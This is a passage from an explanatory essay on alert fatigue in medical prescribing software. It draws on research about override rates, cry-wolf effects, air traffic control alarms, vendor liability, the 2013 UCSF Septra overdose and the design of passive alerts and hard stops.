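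The study may also understate how useful the alerts were when they first appeared. It covered drugs already on patients' lists, and the software keeps showing an alert as long as both interacting drugs remain listed. If a doctor had responded to an alert years earlier by arranging blood tests, the reviewers would have classed it as needing no further action. Tukukino and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and stress that they did not assess alerts at the start of treatment.

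The figure of one in eleven is also less reliable than it looks, because the two reviewers initially disagreed about 56 alerts, more than the 35 they eventually decided warranted action. They agreed on 349, but two people who reject most alerts will often agree by chance. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44.

Other evidence suggests that the Swedish result is not an outlier. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* cites an American study in which clinicians, asked as each alert appeared, rated one in nine as helpful. But the useful alerts in Sweden still mattered. In all 35 cases the doctor could see the alert but did not take the action the reviewers thought justified, for reasons the researchers could not discover.

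### When ignoring an alert is rational

Whether a doctor should act on an alert that is probably wrong depends on what is at stake. Suppose the doctor cannot tell whether a particular alert is right and must either change the order or leave it alone. Let B be the gain from changing a faulty order and C the cost of changing a sound one. If the chance that the alert is right is p, changing the order brings an average gain of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. Heeding the alert pays if the gain is larger than the cost, which is true when

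p > C ÷ (C + B).

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, so an alert with an 8.3% chance of being right is worth heeding. If B is only five times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or 16.7%, and the doctor does better to ignore the same alert.

The totals for the 1,080 alerts in the example give the same answer. The last column shows the result if doctors change every order that triggers an alert, measured in units of the harm from changing one sound order.

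| Gain from changing a faulty order | Threshold for heeding | Net result of heeding all 1,080 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times C | 16.7% | Loss of 540 |
| 11 times C | 8.3% | Neither gain nor loss |
| 20 times C | 4.8% | Gain of 810 |
| 50 times C | 2.0% | Gain of 3,510 |

C can be large in medicine. In the Philadelphia trial described earlier, the near-hard stop delayed necessary treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?*. Bates commented that the delay put the patients waiting for the antibiotic at greater risk than the interaction did.

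B is often smaller than an alert's wording suggests, because it must account for the chance that a faulty order would have done no harm. In the Australian hospitals described earlier, only about 0.5% of potential interactions resulted in harm. An interaction that can kill may therefore have a modest B if deaths are very rare.

The threshold also depends on what the doctor would do in response to the alert. Cancelling an antibiotic may deprive a patient of the best treatment, while an extra clotting test is little burden and may prevent most of the harm that cancelling would. A doctor can therefore sensibly order the test in response to an alert that would not justify cancelling the drug.

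### The cost of reading

Every alert also takes time to read, whether or not it is right. If R is the value of that time, and the doctor reads every alert and then changes every order, the threshold rises to (C + R) ÷ (C + B). When B is 20 times C, an R of half of C raises the threshold from 4.8% to 7.1%, so an alert that is right 8.3% of the time is still worth heeding. If R equals C, the threshold is 9.5% and the same alert is no longer worth heeding.

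However, doctors usually read an alert to judge whether it is right, so even an alert that is often wrong can be worthwhile. Suppose a doctor can always tell after reading it. The doctor then never changes a sound order, so reading is worthwhile if p × B is greater than R, where p is the alert's predictive value, B is the benefit of correcting one faulty order, and R is the burden of reading one alert. At a predictive value of 8.3%, B must be more than 12 times R.

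When B is five times C, blindly heeding every alert causes a loss. If the burden of reading each alert is a quarter of C, and C is one unit, the doctor gains 450 units from the 90 corrected orders and loses 270 units by reading 1,080 alerts. Reading and judging the alerts produces a net gain of 180 units, so ignoring them unread would be a mistake.

Real doctors sometimes misjudge alerts, and reading them takes time. At 20 seconds each, the 1,080 alerts would take six hours to read, or four minutes for each faulty order found. That might be an excellent use of time if the errors were serious, but the alerts interrupt the doctor throughout the day, and the doctor seldom sees the injuries that good alerts prevent.

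The calculation also assumes that the doctor has a reasonable estimate of p. Many clinicians probably judge an alert by their general experience of the software, which can badly mislead them when some types of alert are much more accurate than others. In the Swedish study, a doctor who ignored all the alerts because their average accuracy was poor would have ignored the nine most serious ones, four of which warranted action.

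### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect", after the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work, for the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after repeated false alarms. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, include switching an alarm off as one form of the effect. Their example is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas alarm had been disabled for a year before the disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew. Breznitz also discussed some benefits of false alarms, including that they may keep people aware of a danger.

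Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured the effect in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

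Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true gives worse results than a consistent policy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them will be right only 62.5% of the time, because they will respond to many false alarms and ignore many true ones.

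Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of predictive values, from 10% to 90%. Students in Berlin ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty containers, while also doing mental arithmetic for another task. The researchers kept the alarm's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 60%, and varied the predictive value only by changing how many containers were faulty.

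In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the rational threshold for responding was a 50% chance that the alarm was right. By the second half of the session, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right no more than half the time, 16 ignored over 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

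Ignoring the alarms was therefore sensible for many of these students, and it gave them more time for their arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues add that this choice can be rational for getting the most decisions right and still be unsafe. If the penalty for missing a fault had been 20 times the penalty for a needless repair, ignoring the alarms would have been a serious mistake.

The second experiment let 80 new students check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of the alarms were right, most students checked nearly every one, and nobody ignored as many as 90%. Students in this group made the right decision for 98% of alarms. When 70% of the alarms were right, the figure fell to 82%, because students often acted without checking. The extra checking meant that students in the groups with less reliable alarms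 completed fewer arithmetic tasks than their counterparts in the first experiment.

When the researchers made checking take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth experiment, giving students an additional task affected how they dealt with alarms. These results suggest that a low predictive value is most harmful when people cannot check an alarm or are too busy to. A doctor who already knows that the patient has regular clotting tests can check a warfarin alert in seconds, but one covering an unfamiliar ward at night may need several minutes to read the records.

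Students playing a game for small bonuses may not respond to alerts as doctors do, and results from other settings vary. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which drivers ignored warnings in both the high- and low-reliability conditions. Some earlier driving studies found that compliance changed little as false alarms became more common.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

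The researcher Joachim Meyer divided people's dependence on a warning system into compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. Ruskin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fire alarm. A person who leaves the building as soon as it sounds shows high compliance, and a person who takes its silence as proof that there is no fire shows high reliance.

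Meyer expected false alarms to reduce compliance and missed dangers to reduce reliance. The Berlin experiments broadly support this. In the first, students with very unreliable alarms continued to trust the green light that meant all was well, because it was nearly always right. Other experiments reviewed by Ruskin and colleagues found that each kind of error affected both compliance and reliance. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while missed dangers mainly reduced reliance but also lowered compliance.

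A prescriber may have good reason to comply with few alerts but rely heavily on the software's silence. In the example with 10,000 orders, the software stays silent for 8,920, of which 8,910 are sound. Silence is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for alerts. But the other ten silent orders contain errors, and a doctor who takes silence as approval has no reason to look for them. Override rates measure only compliance with alerts, so they cannot be used to detect this risk.

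### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic control provides the best-known evidence against a simple cry-wolf account. Controllers' software shows a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 actual alerts and found that 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58%.

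Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed or delayed their responses to true ones, as would be expected if false alarms breed neglect. These controllers left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers saw no sign that those alerts were true. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The researchers reported much the same pattern for 497 alerts at five facilities in a conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009).

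Several differences from prescribing could explain this result. About 55% of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 8.3% in the prescribing example. Controllers also watch the aircraft continuously on radar, so they can often check an alert at a glance, much as the students in the second Berlin experiment could check theirs. Ruskin and colleagues attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and their constant engagement with the task.

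The stakes also differ, because an unnecessary change of course usually does little harm, while a collision could kill hundreds of people. B is therefore vastly larger than C, and the threshold for heeding a conflict alert is far below 55%. Controllers who responded to true alerts despite the false ones acted in line with the formula.

Even in aviation, the evidence is less reassuring than that one study suggests. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, and none of those alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

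Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, much higher than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition. Allendoerfer's team counted an alert as a nuisance if it correctly followed the software's rule but gave the controller no useful information. Most of the Swedish drug alerts were unhelpful in the same way.

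The two teams also drew opposite conclusions. Allendoerfer's team urged the US aviation authority to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because these alerts could increase controllers' workload and make them less responsive to real dangers. Wickens's team saw no need to substantially change the software's rules. Both positions fit the records, since controllers can cope well with unnecessary alerts and still work better without them.

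Some air traffic systems also produce a far higher share of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms* reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months as false. The causes included misaligned aircraft position data. With fewer than one alert in 100 correct, controllers there have much less reason to respond than the Americans did, so the American result is a poor guide to what they will do.

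The aviation studies therefore show that skilled people can tolerate many false alarms if they can see the danger for themselves and the alarms are right reasonably often. Prescribers can often see only part of the danger for themselves, and many drug alerts are not right often enough.

### Why alert sets stay noisy

Designers of safety alarms usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "fail-safe approach". Designers set the threshold so low that the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation from normal, and as a result most alarms are false.

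Companies that sell drug databases and ordering software also have a legal reason to include doubtful warnings. In 2012, Ridgely and Greenberg of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, explained that the companies' lawyers were warning them about missing interactions, because a company might face a claim if a combination its software did not flag harmed a patient. The companies responded with what Ridgely and Greenberg call "massively over-inclusive" warnings.

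Kesselheim and colleagues report in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* (2011) that many designers and vendors also sharply limited what customers could change, because they feared liability if a hospital removed a warning that could have prevented an error. Some contracts barred hospitals from changing the severity levels of interaction warnings. Certified software must now let authorised users adjust those levels, so this barrier may have weakened.

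Hospitals have reason to be cautious too, because patients can sue them for failing to maintain safe equipment or enforce adequate policies. Many vendors' contracts also make the hospital responsible for legal claims, even when its staff followed the vendor's instructions. If a hospital's technicians modify the software, even slightly, the vendor may argue that the change caused a patient's injury. A manager who switches off a poor alert therefore takes a visible legal risk to save other people's time.

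The threshold formula helps explain the result. A vendor loses almost nothing from an extra false alarm, while an extra warning might prevent a lawsuit. The vendor's C is therefore close to zero, and almost any chance that a warning is right justifies including it. The clinician has to spend time reading the alert, and the patient bears much of the harm if the doctor wrongly changes a sound order. A doctor can therefore have good reason to ignore a warning even when the vendor was justified in including it.

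Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argue that too many warnings may also increase doctors' risk of malpractice claims. The software records each warning and override, so a patient's lawyer can later show that the doctor dismissed the relevant alert. The record does not show how many useless alerts the doctor had dismissed that day.

### Are the liability fears exaggerated?

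Ridgely and Greenberg searched American legal databases and found very little to support the vendors' fears. One national collection of verdicts and settlements contained perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions, while a general search for medical malpractice returned more than 10,000 results. They concluded that drug interactions accounted for substantially less than one malpractice case in 100, and they found practically no appeal decisions that could set a precedent.

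Legal principles also gave vendors some protection. When Ridgely and Greenberg wrote, no court had applied product liability standards to computer software. They thought it reasonable to assume that courts would treat a vendor much like a drug manufacturer, which can usually meet its duty to patients by warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor, as the trained expert, is then responsible for the decision.

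Adding more warnings doesn't necessarily protect a vendor from lawsuits either. A patient's lawyer could argue that the software was defectively designed because it produced so many trivial alerts that the important ones were useless. Ridgely and Greenberg say it is unclear whether vendors face more legal risk from too many warnings or too few. Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that more finely tailored warnings could reduce alert fatigue without creating a high risk of litigation. To limit that risk further, they recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on the most important warnings.

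The small number of cases is good evidence that such lawsuits were rare, but weaker evidence that vendors could safely remove warnings. Most vendors had not tried removing them, so the courts had had little opportunity to rule on the consequences. Ridgely and Greenberg also did not know how complete the verdict databases were, and most patients who experience a medical error never sue.

A single case can also be very influential. Libby Zion died in a New York hospital in the 1980s, and her family's lawsuit made allegations about a drug interaction, among other things. The case set no legal precedent on interactions, but the controversy led to limits on junior doctors' working hours. A vendor's lawyer who remembers such a case may reasonably worry about being the first to defend a missing warning, even if the average risk is low.

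It therefore seems that vendors would lose in court less often than feared, though the fear remains a plausible explanation of their behavior. Both legal analyses are more than a decade old and concern only the United States, so they cannot show for certain how a court would treat a vendor today.

Removing the legal fear would not make the alerts accurate. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2013) drew on a panel that included representatives of five commercial database companies. The companies said they could not readily use a patient's age or laboratory results because their databases were not closely connected to hospital records. They also lacked good studies of many interactions, so they relied on manufacturers' product labels, which often list interactions that nobody has shown to matter in patients.

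Drug labels can add many alerts. Phansalkar and colleagues cite a study of statins, which lower cholesterol. It found that using dose limits from published research instead of the labels could cut interaction alerts by 55%. Better evidence and closer links to patient records could also improve accuracy, but the work needs funding. A hospital that wants to tailor a commercial database needs clinicians to review the research and agree on changes, and it may have to repeat the review whenever the vendor sends an update.

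## What alert fatigue is, and the evidence for it

Clinicians and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue. They use the term for a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, which they attribute to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. This definition leaves open how too many alerts would lead to the decline. A doctor may have no time to read an alert, may have stopped noticing it, or may have learned that it is usually wrong, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

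### Overload, desensitization and distrust

Overload means that clinicians have more information to sift than they have time or attention for. Desensitization means that they respond less to the same stimulus as it is repeated, just as people stop hearing a ticking clock. Learned distrust means that they expect an alert to be wrong because they have usually found it wrong before.

| Mechanism | When responses should fall | What should restore them |
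|---|---|---|
| Overload | When more alerts appear at once or the work gets more complex | Fewer uninformative alerts, or lighter work |
| Desensitization | In the months after an alert's launch, even if it is accurate | Retiring old alerts or changing how they look |
| Learned distrust | When a type of alert has usually been wrong, however few appear | More accurate alerts, and time for clinicians to notice the improvement |

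Writers on alert fatigue often fail to distinguish overload, desensitization and false alarms. The primer *Alert Fatigue*, for instance, describes busy workers who become desensitized, which combines the first two. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitization separately, but treated false alarms as a source of overload.

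Distrust can be reasonable, unlike overload and desensitization, which make clinicians miss good alerts along with bad ones. As the arithmetic of rare errors showed, a doctor can be right to ignore an alert that is usually wrong. But distrust does harm when it spreads from poor alerts to accurate ones, or when it becomes routine. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes this second danger, in which false alarms make overriding a habit and clinicians then overlook true alerts.

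The mechanisms are hard to tell apart in hospital records. Clinicians learn to distrust alerts over time, so a gradual fall in responses could come from distrust or desensitization. A repeated alert gives the clinician more to read through, is familiar and seldom contains anything new, so any of the three mechanisms could explain why clinicians dismiss it.

### Reminders and drug alerts in New York

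Ancker's team used records from the Institute for Family Health, a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013. In that time the software showed them 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The alerts warned of drug interactions and allergies.

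The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share, with the likelihood of acceptance falling 30% for each additional reminder. The drop is relative, so if one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar clinician who gets one more per visit would accept about 14%, and one who gets two more would accept about 10%.

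These figures suggest that clinicians act on a fairly constant number of reminders per visit. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, accepting 20% means acting on 0.64. At 4.2 reminders and a 14% acceptance rate, the clinician acts on 0.59. A limit on how much a person can do in one visit would produce this pattern, as overload predicts, but the pattern would look much the same if the extra reminders were less useful.

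About a quarter of reminders, and almost a third of drug alerts, had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient within the year. This repetition was also associated with lower acceptance, which fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

If clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient has little reason to reconsider it unless something has changed, so fatigue isn't needed to explain many of these overrides. Ancker's team could not check this because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

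Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence against overload, because both are poor measures of pressure. A part-time doctor with a packed clinic has few visits a year and no time to spare. The researchers had no information about interruptions or time pressure. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload would not predict. The researchers suspected that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many drugs, explained this.

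The study provides much weaker evidence about drug alerts than about reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, and the median clinician accepted almost none. Acceptance that low can hardly fall further, so the researchers had little chance of detecting an effect of repetition or complexity. The estimated effect of repeats was similar to that for reminders, but it was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for other factors. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for doctors.

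### Do alerts wear out?

If clinicians become desensitized to alerts, they should accept a new alert most often in its first months. Ancker and colleagues looked for this decline in six reminders that the health centres launched during the study, using monthly acceptance rates for 46 clinicians. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed an early peak followed by a fall, and the researchers thought this was probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

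The test covered only six reminders. These clinicians were also used to receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one may never have seemed very novel. The result is evidence against the idea that each alert gradually loses its effect after it is introduced, but it does not rule out that clinicians had grown numb to reminders in general before the study began.

Other researchers have found declines. Ancker's team cites a 2012 randomized study by Embi and Leonard of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker's team gives the decline as roughly 2.7% a week, but a steady fall at that rate would have brought the response rate down to about 19%. A fall from 50% to 35% over 36 weeks is about 1% a week.

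This is the clearest case of a fading response. Unlike heeding a drug warning, though, responding to a recruitment alert is a favour to researchers, and ignoring one does not endanger the patient. Doctors' willingness to help may decline faster than their attention to danger.

Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, examined 2,706,395 drug alerts shown to 993 doctors at one teaching hospital in Seoul during the first 18 months of a new records system. The alerts appeared as in-line messages under the prescription, and doctors could carry on without answering them. The researchers counted an override when the doctor left the order in place or, for a dose alert, left the dose unchanged.

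Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The trend changed at month 12, after which overrides rose. The average increase from the first 12 months to the last six was 4.9%, and half of the doctors had increases between 1.5% and 9.3%. Overrides rose more among trainees and fellows than among senior staff, and more among doctors who received more alerts. The arrival of new doctors cannot explain the rise, because the study included only doctors who had written prescriptions in every month.

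Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have caused enough fatigue to increase overrides. But simple desensitization should happen mostly while an alert is still fairly new, so it does not easily explain an increase after a year. The hospital's software also began to show more alerts at about the same time, so overload could explain the increase equally well. So could a change in the quality of the alerts, since the hospital updated its drug database every month. The researchers did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and if the additional alerts were poor, the doctors may have been right to override more of them.

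Individual fatigue is an even less likely explanation over longer periods. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts at two Boston teaching hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The override rate rose over the decade to 89.7% in 2013. Many junior doctors must have come and gone in that time, so the rise cannot be just the same people growing tired. The recorded reactions offer a better clue, since 38.2% of them did not involve the immune system. Many were side effects such as an upset stomach, which doctors have good reason not to treat as an allergy.

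### One depression alert among many

When a researcher compares all alerts in a busy month with all alerts in a quiet one, the alerts may differ in quality as well as number. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, avoided this problem by following a single alert at the University of California, Los Angeles. The alert was passive and appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The researchers counted a response if the doctor used any of the alert's buttons, for example to add a diagnosis or record that treatment had begun.

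The study covered 418 doctors and 55,649 visits between September 2017 and February 2021. For each visit, the researchers counted every reminder, except drug alerts, that the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjusting for differences among doctors and among patients, they estimated the chance of a response as follows.

| Reminders seen in the previous 90 days | Chance of responding to the depression alert |
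|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

The odds of a response were 62% lower in the group with the most reminders than in the group with the fewest. Responses rose slightly between the first two groups, so Murad's team suggested that a modest number of reminders makes doctors more attentive.

Other reminders in the same visit also reduced responses, from 35.2% when there were none to 29.7% when there were three or more. This effect appeared only among doctors in the middle two groups. Those who had seen more than 720 reminders rarely responded even to a lone reminder, so overload at that moment cannot explain why they ignored it. The cause must come from earlier weeks, and could be desensitization to reminders in general or distrust of them.

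The timing supports the same conclusion. The monthly response rate stayed between 50% and 60% until early 2019, which is hard to explain if clinicians respond less to an alert because it is repeated. In June 2019 the average number of competing reminders doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit, and the response rate then declined gradually over many months.

Differences between doctors who see many reminders and those who see few do not seem to explain the result. It barely changed when the researchers used a model that compared each doctor's visits only with that doctor's other visits. However, the model did not adjust for the date. Reminders increased while responses fell, so anything else that changed gradually over the same months could look like an effect of reminders.

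Doctors may also have treated a patient's depression without responding to the alert. Psychiatrists had one of the lowest response rates, 7.8%, and they probably weren't neglecting depression. The odds of a response rose by about 5% with each additional point on the depression score, which the alert displayed at the top. This suggests that doctors had not stopped reading the alert altogether, though some may have noticed for themselves how ill the patient was.

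### The sceptical case

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no significant correlation between the number of alerts a doctor received and the share they overrode. If large numbers of alerts caused overrides, doctors who received fewer should have overridden a smaller share. The study took place in a large teaching hospital system that had worked hard to reduce its alerts. Over four days, 461 doctors saw 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts, an average of only 1.3 per doctor per day, and overrode 93% of them. Bryant's team concluded that alert fatigue "does not seem to contribute".

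The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The average doctor saw about five alerts in the four days, too few to estimate one person's override rate reliably. The team reports that alert numbers accounted for 3% of the variation in override rates, with a p-value of 0.41. With 461 separate data points, a relationship of that size would be highly significant. The p-value fits about 25 points, so the researchers probably grouped the doctors before running the test. A test on so few groups could easily miss a real effect. Override rates near 100% also leave little room for variation.

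The doctors in the study saw only one or two drug alerts a day, too few to overwhelm them, but they still overrode almost all of them. The study counted only two types of alert, so other alarms and reminders may have tired them. But distrust is a simpler explanation, because a doctor who has learned that an alert is usually wrong will dismiss it whether it appears once a day or 50 times. A targeting critic that rarely objected could be ignored for the same reason if its few objections were poor.

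Van der Sijs's 2006 review also found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. She and four colleagues looked at individual decisions in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (2010). They watched 18 hospital doctors enter 35 orders for invented patients in a simulation. They did not tell the doctors what the test was about. The orders set off 13 different alerts.

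The doctors handled 30% of the alerts incorrectly, by taking the wrong action, giving a wrong reason or both. The researchers classed 63% of these errors as rule-based, meaning that the doctor thought about the alert but applied a rule that did not fit. Ancker and colleagues report that doctors mishandled only eight of the 211 alerts (about 4%, or roughly one error in eight) by acting automatically, without conscious attention, which is the kind of error that suggests fatigue. Most of the errors in this simulation came from faulty reasoning, which showing fewer alerts or making them look new would not necessarily correct.

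Some evidence connects the number of alerts with bad decisions. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of warfarin interactions in which experts reviewed patients' records to identify inappropriate overrides. These overrides were associated only with the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. They also cite a randomized trial of public health messages sent to clinicians by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that a recipient remembered the content. Both results support overload as an explanation, and the warfarin study is especially useful because it separated inappropriate overrides from appropriate ones.

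### A condition without an agreed test

Most of this disagreement persists because researchers have no standard way to tell whether alert fatigue is present. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition and found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Researchers can't use that definition to test whether a large number of alerts causes fatigue, because it already treats the two as the same thing.

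Ray's team argues that differences in override rates between types of alert can help show whether fatigue is the main problem. If it were, clinicians should override every type at a similar rate, including the useful ones. In the large outpatient study described earlier, the rates varied widely, so clinicians were evidently telling the types apart. They may still have misjudged some types, in which case the remedy would be to make the danger clearer. A hospital that cut back alerts instead might remove warnings that patients needed.

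Ray's team proposes measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other influences. This improves on the override rate because it would not count a doctor as fatigued for correctly dismissing more bad alerts, or for a brief dip in appropriate responses during a busy winter.

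Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing. The Seoul and Los Angeles studies both found a decline, but neither would meet the proposal's criteria because neither judged whether the responses were appropriate. Measuring fatigue this way would also be expensive, since experts would have to review records at the start and again months later. A hospital that has used alerts for 20 years has no baseline from before fatigue could set in. Its new doctors may not supply one either, because many will have learned to dismiss alerts during their training.

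Even after confirming a decline, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time to identify its cause. For example, they could change an alert's appearance while keeping the rule that triggers it the same, or make the rule more accurate while showing the same number of alerts.

### The San Francisco overdose

The best-known case of alert fatigue happened in 2013 at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease had come in for a routine bowel examination. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets of Septra, the antibiotic in the earlier warfarin example, instead of the one tablet he regularly took to prevent infections.

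In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, traces how the error happened. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, and hospital policy required doctors to order drugs by weight for any child under 40 kilograms. The junior doctor ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which came to 193 milligrams. The standard tablet contains 160 milligrams, or 17% less. Another policy barred the pharmacist from approving the order because the gap was larger than 5%, so he texted the doctor to ask her to enter 160 milligrams.

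She reopened the order, typed "160" and accepted it. But for children under 40 kilograms, the software treated the number as milligrams per kilogram. It multiplied 160 by the child's weight, 38.6 kilograms, and got a dose of more than 6,000 milligrams.

In the interview *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter says that the doctor and the pharmacist each got an overdose alert and clicked out of it. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse thought the dose was strange and wondered whether the boy was part of a research study. She scanned the first tablet's barcode, which confirmed the number on the order, and gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

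Wachter blames the number of alerts. UCSF's doctors received 30,000 a month and its pharmacists 160,000. There is evidence that the doctor in this case was overloaded, since EyeWorld, an ophthalmology magazine, quotes Wachter describing her task list as "brimming with dozens" of items when the alert appeared. But if the 30,000 alerts were spread across 1,000 doctors, a number chosen only for illustration, each would have seen about one a day, much like the doctors in Bryant's study. Overload is a more convincing explanation for the pharmacists, who received over five times as many alerts. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) reports that the hospital's investigation found their satellite pharmacy too busy and prone to distractions.

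Distrust fits the doctor's decision better. The chapter *The Doctor* in Wachter's book describes the alerts as a constant nuisance to her, triggered even by an order for Tylenol every four hours for a child's fever. Wachter opens his chapter on alerts with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The doctor also had a reason to expect a false alarm in this case, because she had just corrected the dose at the pharmacist's request. The pharmacist therefore also had reason to think the order was now right.

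Desensitization has the least support here. The doctor had used the same brand of software in medical school, so she had had years to get used to its warnings, but these accounts don't show that she had ever paid them more attention. Redesigning the alert box might not have changed her expectation that it would be wrong.

The nurse's mistake was to trust the technology too much, which none of the three mechanisms explains. The barcode check could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, but she took the match as a sign that the order was correct. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) applies this explanation to everyone involved, saying that they all followed the dose in the record. That seems right for the nurse but incomplete for the doctor and the pharmacist, who trusted the order on the screen but also dismissed the same software's warning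 about it.

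## Passive messages, pop-ups and hard stops

The junior doctor in the San Francisco case dismissed the overdose alert with a click. If the software had made her phone a colleague first, she might have had to say aloud that she wanted 38½ tablets, and one of them would probably have noticed the mistake. That is the argument for making alerts harder to ignore, and researchers have tested several ways of doing it. Asking doctors to give a reason for overriding the alert had very little effect. Blocking the order had a large effect, but it also kept some patients from drugs they needed.

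### The price of ignoring an alert

Designers can rank alerts by how much trouble a user must take to ignore them.

| Type of alert | What the user must do to go ahead | What the hospital gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Nothing | A warning that costs almost no time | The user never sees it |
| Soft stop | Close the box, sometimes after giving a reason | The user at least knows that there is a warning | Users click without reading, or pick any reason |
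| Near-hard stop | Get another person to lift the block | A pause and perhaps a second opinion | A needed drug arrives late or never |
| Hard stop | Nothing will work within the software | The order cannot slip through | A patient who is a genuine exception goes untreated, or staff find a way round the software |

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is an alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which most hospitals would call a soft stop. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts near-hard stops, which a call to a pharmacist or specialist can lift, as hard stops. A hospital manager who reads that hard stops work therefore needs to check what the doctors in the study could still do after the alert appeared.

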